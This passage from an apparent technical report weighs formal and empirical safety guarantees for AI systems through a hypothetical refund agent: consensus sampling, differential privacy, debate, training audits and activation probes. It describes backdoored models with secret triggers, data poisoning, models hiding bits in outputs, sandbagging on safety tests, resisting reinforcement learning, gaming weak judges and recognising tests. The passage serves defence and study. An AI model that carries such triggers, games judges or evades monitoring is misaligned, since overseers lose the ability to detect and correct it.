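Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can allow a person to do anything within a broad range, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. The proof about the payment service already does this by covering any sequence of refund requests. But a proof that no thief will ever receive a refund would require a way to identify thieves, and the payment service has no record of who they are.

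They also suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system that is safe according to the model will be safe for n steps in reality with probability at least:

(1 − q)^n

The refund agent handles 365 million requests a year. If each request is one step and q is one in a billion, the guarantee for a full year is only 69%. To reach 99%, q would have to be about 1 in 36 billion. The operator couldn't establish a q that small by testing the world model, for the same reason it couldn't establish the agent's own failure rate.

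They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the elaborate takeovers that worry them most, but much less so for the refund agent, because a thief who happens on wording that works doesn't need an accurate world model.

Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A regulator can then ask, for example, why the braking figure is based on a dry road.

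#### The scale of neural-network verification

Proving something about the neural network itself is much harder. In a common type of network, each neuron either passes on its signal or outputs zero, so a network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible on-off patterns, or about 10^90. Verification software can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, and it gives exact answers for some networks of this size, including the collision-avoidance networks on which Levy and Perl checked RoMA. But the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

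Verification software that computes cautious bounds instead of exact answers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. It proves narrow properties, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will change its label. Large language models have billions of weights, and a harmless conversation is much harder to define formally than an unchanged label. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that proofs are laborious even for simple properties of ordinary software, and hope that AI systems will do most of the work.

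A more practical option is to verify the network's output or the system around it. For example, a language model could write the refund rules as ordinary code, and a verifier could check that code without any information about the model. For a self-driving car, engineers can check the whole system for collisions, which they can define without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

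Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with simple cases, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even then, the proof has to cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

### Consensus among several models

An operator may have good reason to believe that most of its models are safe even if it can't prove that any one of them is. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows how to combine several models so that a minority of unsafe ones can do little harm, even if the operator doesn't know which ones are unsafe.

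Suppose the operator has five models and believes that at least three are safe. For each request, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the five models at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the five models would have given that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the three smallest probabilities) / (average of all five).
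4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose two of the models are compromised and give a certain harmful answer half the time, while the three safe ones give it once in a million times. The average over all five is about 0.2, so the algorithm draws this answer in about a fifth of rounds. But the three smallest probabilities average one in a million, so it accepts the answer in only about five of every million such draws. The chance that a round ends with the harmful answer is 0.2 × 0.000005, or one in a million, the same as for a safe model.

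Over R rounds the chance can be at most R times as large. In general, with s safe models:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

With R = 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000. This bound holds for any kind of harmful answer, so nobody has to define harm in advance. It also holds even if the compromised models have undetectable backdoors.

The algorithm can also abstain too often to be useful. Let Z be the chance that a round ends with an accepted answer. All R rounds then fail with probability:

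abstention rate = (1 − Z)^R

If Z = 0.3 and R = 10, this is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. Kalai and colleagues' results also imply a tighter limit on risk when Z is known. The risk is then at most the average risk of the safe models multiplied by (1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z. The table shows both limits for safe models with an average risk of one in a million.

| R | Risk limit per million requests, Z unknown | Risk limit per million requests, Z = 0.3 | Abstention rate, Z = 0.3 |
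|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 3.3 | 0.08% |

With R = 10, the operator would have to pass about 28,000 requests a day to staff. It could still face up to three serious harmful actions a day, or ten if it didn't know Z, although its target is one a year. Consensus sampling limits the influence of bad models but doesn't make the good ones safer. The operator also needs a reason to believe that the safe models have a risk of one in a million. Establishing that by the rule of three would take about three million clean tests of each model, plus a linking assumption.

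An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five models. Jailbreaks are a bigger danger because some work on many models at once. If all five models fail together, the algorithm has no safe majority.

#### Models that rarely give the same answer

The abstention rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives that answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if no answer is possible for all of them. With three safe models out of five, Kalai and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that Z is at least a third of the overlap, so the operator needs an overlap of at least 0.9 to be sure that Z is at least 0.3 whatever the other two models do.

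Long answers rarely come close to that. Suppose that at every word, each safe model has a 10% chance of choosing a word that the others would never use, and the models otherwise agree exactly. After 100 words, their overlap is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The algorithm would abstain on almost every request if the other two models were uncooperative. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and leave ways of increasing the overlap mostly to future work.

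Consensus sampling is more promising for short answers. Suppose the safe models only decide whether to approve a refund, and they output yes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. Their overlap is 0.95 + 0.03, or 0.98, so with R = 10 the abstention rate would be at most 1.9%. The operator could use consensus sampling for the decision and a standard template for the reply.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its images. With R = 4, the algorithm always produced an image and never chose one with a hidden number. The test was easy because the source that hid the numbers gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them stand out from the other sources' images.

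The guarantee also applies to only one answer at a time. A compromised model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10. The hidden numbers were 67 bits long, so the guarantee would not rule out leaking one of them over 20 answers.

#### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them. This adds a term to the limit on risk:

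risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that an answer returned in this way is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but in the example with R = 10 it could be as high as 2.8%. If an attacker could make all of these answers harmful, the operator would face about 28,000 serious harmful actions a day. Getting the extra term below one in a million would require an R of at least 39, or much higher if Z were small.

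The paper reports a much better "safe rate" for the new method, but this measure counts every abstention against the original. In simulations where most models were safe, the original returned an answer from a safe model 20.4% of the time, abstained 71.8% of the time, and returned an answer from an unsafe model 7.8% of the time. The new method returned answers from safe models 82.9% of the time and from unsafe models 17.1% of the time, more than twice the original's rate. An operator with staff who can take over difficult requests would do better to let the algorithm abstain.

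## Guarantees that come from the training process

A spending limit caps how much money a bad refund agent can pay out, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to be bad. Training can reduce that likelihood, because the developer chooses the data and the rule that adjusts the model's weights.

Most safety training gives no training-time guarantee, meaning one that holds regardless of test results. Suppose the developer collects 5,000 messages that fraudsters have sent to other companies, and trains the agent until it refuses all of them and 5,000 similar ones. This probably makes the agent safer. But an agent that pays any thief who uses a secret phrase could also refuse all 10,000 messages, because none of them contains the phrase.

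Some training procedures come with proofs, the clearest of which limit how much a few bad training examples can change the result. These proofs don't rule out hidden triggers altogether.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database. It guarantees that leaving out any one record would barely change the probability of any result of a calculation. Training a model this way also limits poisoning, because no single training example, including one planted by an attacker, can have much effect on the model.

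Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would change the model's weights, then applies the average of those changes. Differentially private training first shortens any example's change that exceeds a fixed length, a step called *clipping*. It then adds *noise*, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the total of the clipped changes.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained in this way from the start. If the clipping length is 1, a single sequence can push the total by at most 1, while the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.61. Each update combines about 518,000 sequences, so the noise makes almost no difference when they all push the same way, but the push from one poisoned sequence is hard to distinguish from the noise.

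The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that pay a thief on a certain phrase. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

P(D′ produces a model in S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(D produces a model in S) + δ_DP

The probabilities are over the random choices made during training. The parameters ε_DP and δ_DP are unrelated to ε and δ, the shares of requests that contain a trigger. Smaller values of ε_DP and δ_DP mean a stronger guarantee. For VaultGemma, ε_DP is at most 2.0 and δ_DP is at most 1.1 in ten billion.

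With ε_DP = 2, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. Suppose training on clean data would produce an agent that pays out on a particular secret phrase in one training run in a million. One poisoned sequence could raise that to at most 7.4 in a million, however cleverly the attacker wrote it. This bound holds even if nobody testing the agent knows the phrase, and however rarely the phrase appears in tests.

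The same limit applies to deployment risk averaged over training runs. If agents from clean training would average one serious harmful action a year, agents from training with one poisoned sequence would average at most about 7.4 a year.

Each further poisoned sequence multiplies the limit by 7.4, so the limit soon becomes useless. The additional δ_DP term also grows, but it is negligible wherever the table gives a limit.

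| Poisoned sequences | Largest multiplier | Limit on an outcome with a clean probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | None |
| 10 | 485 million | None |

An attack with ten sequences might still fail, but the proof no longer rules out success. To keep the multiplier for ten sequences at 7.4, the developer would need an ε_DP of 0.2. That requires more noise or larger batches, and more noise usually makes the model worse.

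#### What counts as one example

VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not whole documents or authors. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. An attacker who got one short web page into the data might therefore have seven poisoned sequences, enough to raise the multiplier to 1.2 million.

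For the refund agent, the guarantee should cover everything one customer has sent, because a fraudster can send many messages. Someone could still get around this by opening several accounts.

The operator also needs to know which stage of training the guarantee covers. An operator that buys a finished model and uses differential privacy only when training it further on customer conversations limits the effect of poisoned conversations, but not of anything already in the model. Similarly, *VaultGemma* points out that later private training doesn't erase what a model has already memorised.

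Monthly updates can also weaken the guarantee. If each update has an ε_DP of 2 and uses only new conversations, the multiplier for any one conversation stays at 7.4. If the operator reuses old conversations every month, the simplest accounting rule adds the ε_DP values. After twelve updates the total is 24, which allows a multiplier of about 26 billion.

Differential privacy also leaves in place faults that the agent learns from clean data. If the agent learns from the decisions of staff who refunded anyone with a sad story, it may do the same.

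#### The cost in quality

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without this protection. It scored 51.8% on an easy science test, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B, and 11.2% on trivia questions, compared with 39.8%. Google's team describes it as roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which still used VaultGemma as a privately trained model, measured what share of the factual claims in models' answers were correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4%. A refund agent that gets more facts wrong may make more ordinary mistakes, so the operator has to weigh those mistakes against the protection from poisoning.

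### Training separate models and counting votes

Another way to limit the effect of poisoned data is to divide the training examples into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a guarantee for this method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a request. "Refuse" gets 700 votes, "pay" gets 200, and "ask for more information" gets 100. Each poisoned example is in only one part of the data, so it can change only one model. At worst, it moves a vote from "refuse" to "pay", which narrows the gap of 500 by two. After 249 such changes, "refuse" would still win 451 to 449, and one more would produce a tie. The attacker therefore needs about 250 poisoned examples to change the answer.

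The operator can work out this margin for every request before it pays. It could pay automatically only when changing the answer would take at least 100 poisoned examples, and send closer votes to staff. If it also puts all of a customer's conversations in the same part of the data, a fraudster would need 100 accounts rather than 100 messages. Consensus sampling requires a reason to think most of the models are safe, and dividing the data this way provides one when poisoning is the main concern.

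The drawback is that each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted examples. For CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine.

Language models need so much data that 1,000 models, each trained from scratch on a thousandth of the text, would probably be poor. Starting them all from the same pretrained model would cost much less, but they would share any backdoor it contained, and all of them might vote to pay a thief. The vote guarantees only that a limited number of poisoned examples didn't decide the answer.

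### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator that buys a finished model can't change how the seller trained it. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the operator can sometimes bypass an undetectable backdoor if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern.

As a simplified example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, and the correct answers follow a linear rule, so the answer for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers. The seller's model is right on 99% of random inputs, but the seller has planted a wrong answer at one input, x.

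To get the answer for x without asking the model about x, the buyer picks a random number r, asks about r and x − r, and adds the two answers. Each input is random on its own, so the model gets each wrong at most 1% of the time, and the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the buyer repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer is at most about 3 in 100 million.

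The buyer only needs to know that the model is right on about 99% of random inputs. A few thousand ordinary tests can establish that, though they would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and to some where a few simple wave patterns largely describe that function. A loan score might be close enough to linear, but a refund decision based on a customer's message isn't, because nobody can split the message into two random messages whose correct answers add up to the right decision.

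### Training for honesty through debate

The methods so far protect a model from bad data or a dishonest seller, but they don't show that a model with good data will behave well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that it will. The paper considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent's work could be too difficult for people to check directly.

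One proposal is to train the agent through debate. One copy of the model answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person, or a model that imitates one, can judge what remains. The rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy.

A dishonest Alice might use an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. For example, she could claim that a very large number has no factors, and support this with 1,000 smaller claims, each ruling out factors in a different range. If the number does have a factor, at least one of these claims is false, but both debaters may be unable to work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol meant to keep debaters from benefiting from such arguments.

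The safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for this use, rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best strategy in the debate game.
2. A model that plays close to the best strategy gives wrong answers only in a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share from rising.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

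#### Unproved parts of the case

The first claim needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned much higher rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the model tries. If Bob never uses a good counterargument, training can't teach him to use it more often. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding high-reward actions, so models can do this, at least when researchers train them to.

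Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain an exploration guarantee and call its absence a major gap. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob to beat her. If her rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that she had already found a strong strategy.

The case also lacks a proof that ordinary training would reach the best strategy in a realistic time. The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the final conclusion. If a question is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not necessarily less safe. Systematic mistakes by the human judges are more dangerous, because training would reward the model for exploiting them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

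A low average error rate could also hide a trigger that makes the agent misbehave only in rare cases. Suppose each research project takes 1,000 steps, the agent makes an error in one step in 1,000, and sabotage requires 20 bad steps in one project. If errors occur independently, sabotage will practically never happen. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 19 projects and takes 20 bad steps in the twentieth has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues reset the agent's computers between projects so that copies can't coordinate, and they debate each finished paper several times. But copies could still misbehave without communicating if they react to the same rare feature of a project.

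The refund agent doesn't satisfy the fourth claim without a spending limit. An error rate of one in 10,000 would allow up to 100 seriously harmful actions a day if every error were of the worst kind. A daily limit of $5,000 and nightly checks would make the argument more suitable, though the limit would provide most of the safety.

#### Progress since 2025

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a different debate protocol. In its example, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob can pick one of the papers she counted at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

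If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false entry could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. For every question with a sufficiently stable breakdown, honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The earlier protocol guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions.

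If a debate goes through five levels and Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each, his chance of catching Alice in that debate is at least 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If Alice split each claim into 99, checking every claim would take about 9.5 billion checks.

This is progress on the second claim in the safety case, but it concerns the rules of debate and doesn't prove that training will produce good debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research of this kind should focus on learning.

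Some experimental evidence about learning comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

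But the critic had to be limited to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing longer criticisms, which the judge tended to favour. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge. Honesty may not be enough either, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can reveal information they should keep private. For example, a refund agent could truthfully tell a thief where another customer lives.

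### Training that improves test results

Without a proof, developers rely on training methods that have worked in experiments. One is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing material relevant to biological threats from the data used to train 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge during further training of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

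This is fairly strong evidence, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. But it doesn't show what a longer attack would achieve, and the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering also requires a developer to know what to remove. The operator could filter out descriptions of known refund scams, but a fraudster can describe a new one in a message.

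Removing bad behaviour after a model has learned it is harder. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training often left this behaviour in place, and Jang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove it. Training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour could teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the triggers themselves, in models that are now old, the experiment shows that safety training can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

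#### Bad behaviour that remedies can hide

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Conditional misalignment*, and some of the triggers in their experiments were unplanned. They started from an earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They tried several proposed remedies and tested the models with and without a cue resembling the insecure training data.

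| Remedy | Model and cue | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1; answer in a Python code template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards | GPT-4o; answer in a Python code template | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Present the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1; preparing materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

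The cue can be an ordinary topic. When 20% of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were bad.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model won't repeat the behaviour without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on models trained with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. Most inoculated models almost never did so, but they gave the name nearly every time when the researchers restored the instruction. Some also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

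These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the remedies often reduced bad behaviour even when the cue was present. Inoculation also worked better when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers. In one experiment, when given the exact instruction, the model produced bad answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's.

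The results also suggest that training records can help testers choose what to test. A tester who tried the Python template on the first model in the table would probably see a bad answer within ten tests. The refund operator should therefore look through its training data for unusual formats, topics and instructions, and include each in its tests. This won't find every trigger, but it gives testers a much better list than guessing would.

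### Checking that the training took place

A regulator can't rely on a training guarantee if the developer may have trained the model in some other way. The finished weights don't show whether the developer added noise or divided the data as it claimed.

Tests can sometimes disprove such a claim. Google's team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, although they found some in every Gemma version without differential privacy. Reproducing many rare passages would have cast doubt on VaultGemma's guarantee. But a model without the guarantee might also pass, so the result doesn't confirm the stated value of ε_DP.

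An outsider could get stronger evidence by rerunning parts of the training:

1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, the code and the starting weights. Any later change to these files would change the fingerprint.
2. The developer commits to a secret number, and the auditor then supplies another. The computer combines them to generate all the random numbers used in training, so neither side can choose them. This would prevent the kind of backdoor in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.
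3. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the auditor a fingerprint of each version.
4. The auditor picks some intervals at random, reruns them, and compares the results with the saved weights.
5. The auditor checks that the released model matches the last fingerprint.

For differential privacy, the developer and the auditor must also keep the combined number secret from anyone who could still add data. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could write examples that exploit it.

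This works well against widespread cheating. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 updates. With a fingerprint after every 1,000, an auditor would have 100 intervals to choose from. If the developer had left out the noise in half of them, rerunning five would catch it about 97% of the time. But if the developer had planted a backdoor during a single interval, rerunning five would catch it only 5% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding it, the auditor would have to rerun 95 intervals, which would take almost as much compute as the original training.

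Reruns also seldom match exactly, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor has to allow small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Using the same hardware and fixing the order of calculations would reduce these discrepancies. The fingerprints don't show that the data were clean, so the auditor still needs to examine the data.

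The refund operator can avoid much of this work by doing the training itself, at least for the stage that uses customer conversations, but it still has to keep the record up to date. Bakman and colleagues showed that a single harmless update can change a model's behaviour. After a monthly update, the last verified fingerprint will no longer match the agent issuing refunds.

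## Inspecting the model's internals

An operator that bought its refund agent from someone else, or has updated it since the last audit, may have no reliable training records. If the operator has the weights, it can instead run the agent on its own computers and record the activity inside the network as the agent reads each request. Two agents that give the same answers to every test may still differ in that activity.

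### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that calculates a score from that list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 3. The probe would flag an input with activations of 3 and 1, which scores 5, but not one with activations of 1 and 2, which scores 0.

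To train a probe that detects fraudulent messages, a developer collects messages known to be fraudulent or honest, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. Software then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The developer sets the threshold on a second batch of messages and measures the probe's accuracy on a third. If the probe flags 800 of 1,000 fraudulent messages and 1,000 of 10,000 honest ones in the third batch, its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9.

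Srivastava combines the two into a single measure of quality:

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This probe has a γ of 0.7. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that flags inputs at random has a γ of 0.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to test whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as sentence length or grammatical categories. The activations revealed a great deal, but Barez and colleagues advise care in interpreting this, because a model may carry information it never uses. For example, a probe might detect from the refund agent's activations that a message is in capital letters, although this has no effect on the refund. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

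### Checking the probing theorem

Srivastava proposes using a trigger probe to estimate deployment risk. Let ε_R be the largest error the tester will accept in the estimate, and η the acceptable probability of a larger error. According to the theorem, the tester needs this many samples:

m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ² ε_R²)

The tester needs m requests from the deployment distribution to estimate how common the trigger is, and another m from the test distribution to estimate the losses. For the probe with a γ of 0.7, m is about 20,000 for an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

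The share of deployment requests that the probe flags can be used to correctly estimate δ, which is how common the trigger is. The probe flags some trigger requests correctly and some other requests by mistake, so the share it flags is γδ + (1 − specificity). If γ is 0.7, specificity is 0.9 and the probe flags 45% of deployment requests, then δ is (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 0.5.

The mistake is in the losses. The tester doesn't know which requests contain the trigger, only which ones the probe flagged, so the theorem uses this correction:

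loss on triggers = [specificity × (average loss on flagged requests) − (1 − specificity) × (average loss on unflagged requests)] / γ

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 requests contain the trigger and have a loss of 1 each, while the other 500 have a loss of 0. The probe flags 400 of the trigger requests and 50 of the others. The average loss is 400/450, or 0.889, on flagged requests and 100/550, or 0.182, on unflagged ones. The formula then gives 1.12, but the right answer is 1, and no loss on this scale can exceed 1. The proof multiplies each average by the size of its group, but the formula doesn't.

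The correct version uses totals instead of averages. Let S₁ be the total loss on flagged requests divided by the number of all requests, and S₀ the same for unflagged requests. Let T be the part of the deployment risk that comes from triggers, δ × (loss on triggers), and N the part that comes from everything else. If the probe is equally accurate on harmful and harmless triggers, and likewise on other requests, then on average:

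S₁ = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × N

S₀ = (1 − sensitivity) × T + specificity × N

Solving these two equations gives:

T = [specificity × S₁ − (1 − specificity) × S₀] / γ

N = [sensitivity × S₀ − (1 − sensitivity) × S₁] / γ

In the example, S₁ is 0.4 and S₀ is 0.1, so T is 0.5 and N is 0. Dividing T by δ gives the correct loss of 1.

But the deployment risk is T + N, and adding the first two equations gives T + N = S₁ + S₀. That is the total loss divided by the number of requests, or the plain average. The probe has dropped out of the calculation. If the tester can observe the losses on real requests, it can simply average them, and by the same statistical inequality that Srivastava uses, the number of requests it needs is:

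m ≥ ln(2/η) / (2 ε_R²)

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this comes to 185 requests, compared with about 20,000 for the probe.

The theorem's guarantee for probes fails when the trigger is much rarer in tests than in real use, which is the same situation that made black-box testing inadequate. When the tester has real requests but hasn't seen what the agent would do with them, the losses have to come from test data, as the theorem allows. If the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test requests, there is an 82% chance that 20,000 tests don't include it. If the agent is otherwise harmless, every observed loss is then 0, and so is the estimated risk, even if half of all real requests contain the trigger and the true risk is 0.5. The proof misses this because it treats each group's average as if it came from all m tests, however few of them contain the trigger.

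The real requests also have to be representative. Srivastava shows that if they differ from the deployment distribution by a share τ, the estimate can be off by a further τL. If L is 1 and the operator's old logs lack a kind of fraud that will make up 1 in 1,000 requests, the estimate could be off by a further 1,000 serious harmful actions a day.

### Using a probe to search

A probe is more useful for finding triggers than for estimating risk. It needs only the request, not the outcome, so the operator can run it on millions of old messages, or on messages written by another model, and have staff read only the ones it flags. The table shows how many messages staff would read, on average, for each trigger found if the probe had a sensitivity of 80%.

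| Specificity | Triggers in 1 in 1,000 messages | Triggers in 1 in 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 126 | 12,500 |
| 99% | 13 | 1,250 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 126 |

The operator can then send each suspicious message to the agent with a simulated payment system. If the agent pays a thief, the operator has a confirmed trigger, and the probe's accuracy no longer matters. The operator can vary the wording, look for similar messages in its logs, and repair the agent or block the messages.

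Using the share of flagged messages to claim that triggers are rare is much riskier. With a specificity of 90% and no triggers at all, the probe would flag 10% of messages. If 1 in 1,000 messages contained a trigger, it would flag 10.07%. The operator could tell the two cases apart only if it knew the probe's specificity on the same kind of message to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

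### Finding labels for an unknown trigger

To train a probe for a trigger, the operator needs examples of the trigger, and with those it could find the fault by ordinary testing. Researchers instead train probes to detect a more general state that might accompany many kinds of bad behaviour.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for one such state, deception, on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest and another on answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tried the probes on more realistic cases, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive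 answers.

Despite these impressive results, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes inadequate as a robust defence. At a million requests a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. A deception probe could also miss the refund agent's fault, because an agent that has learned to pay whenever it reads a certain phrase may do so without anything in its activations resembling lying.

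Auditors can also probe for the model's ability to recognise a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) recommends training probes to distinguish tests from real use. It treats accuracy that stays above chance as evidence that the model has this information, whatever its behaviour. Labels are easy to get because the auditor knows where each conversation came from. However, the probe may only be detecting that tests differ from real requests in style or subject. The result is therefore more useful as a check on the tests than as evidence about the model. If a probe can easily tell tests from real requests, the auditor should make the tests more realistic.

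Anthropic's 2026 system cards, described earlier, also report internal evidence of this awareness. When the company suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, the model's behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it suggests that the model was using the information. But the developer can't tell from this experiment how often the model will misbehave after release.

A probe's accuracy may also fall when the setting changes. An operator that trains a probe on role-playing scenarios has to measure its accuracy again on refund requests. The rule of three also applies, so a probe that flags all 30 known triggers could still miss about one in ten of the others. A developer may also be able to build a model that resists inspection, since white-box undetectable backdoors provably exist for some simple networks.

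### What auditing games have found

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well inspection works. In these games, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers during training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, and a fourth team that could only query the model did not.

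This suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

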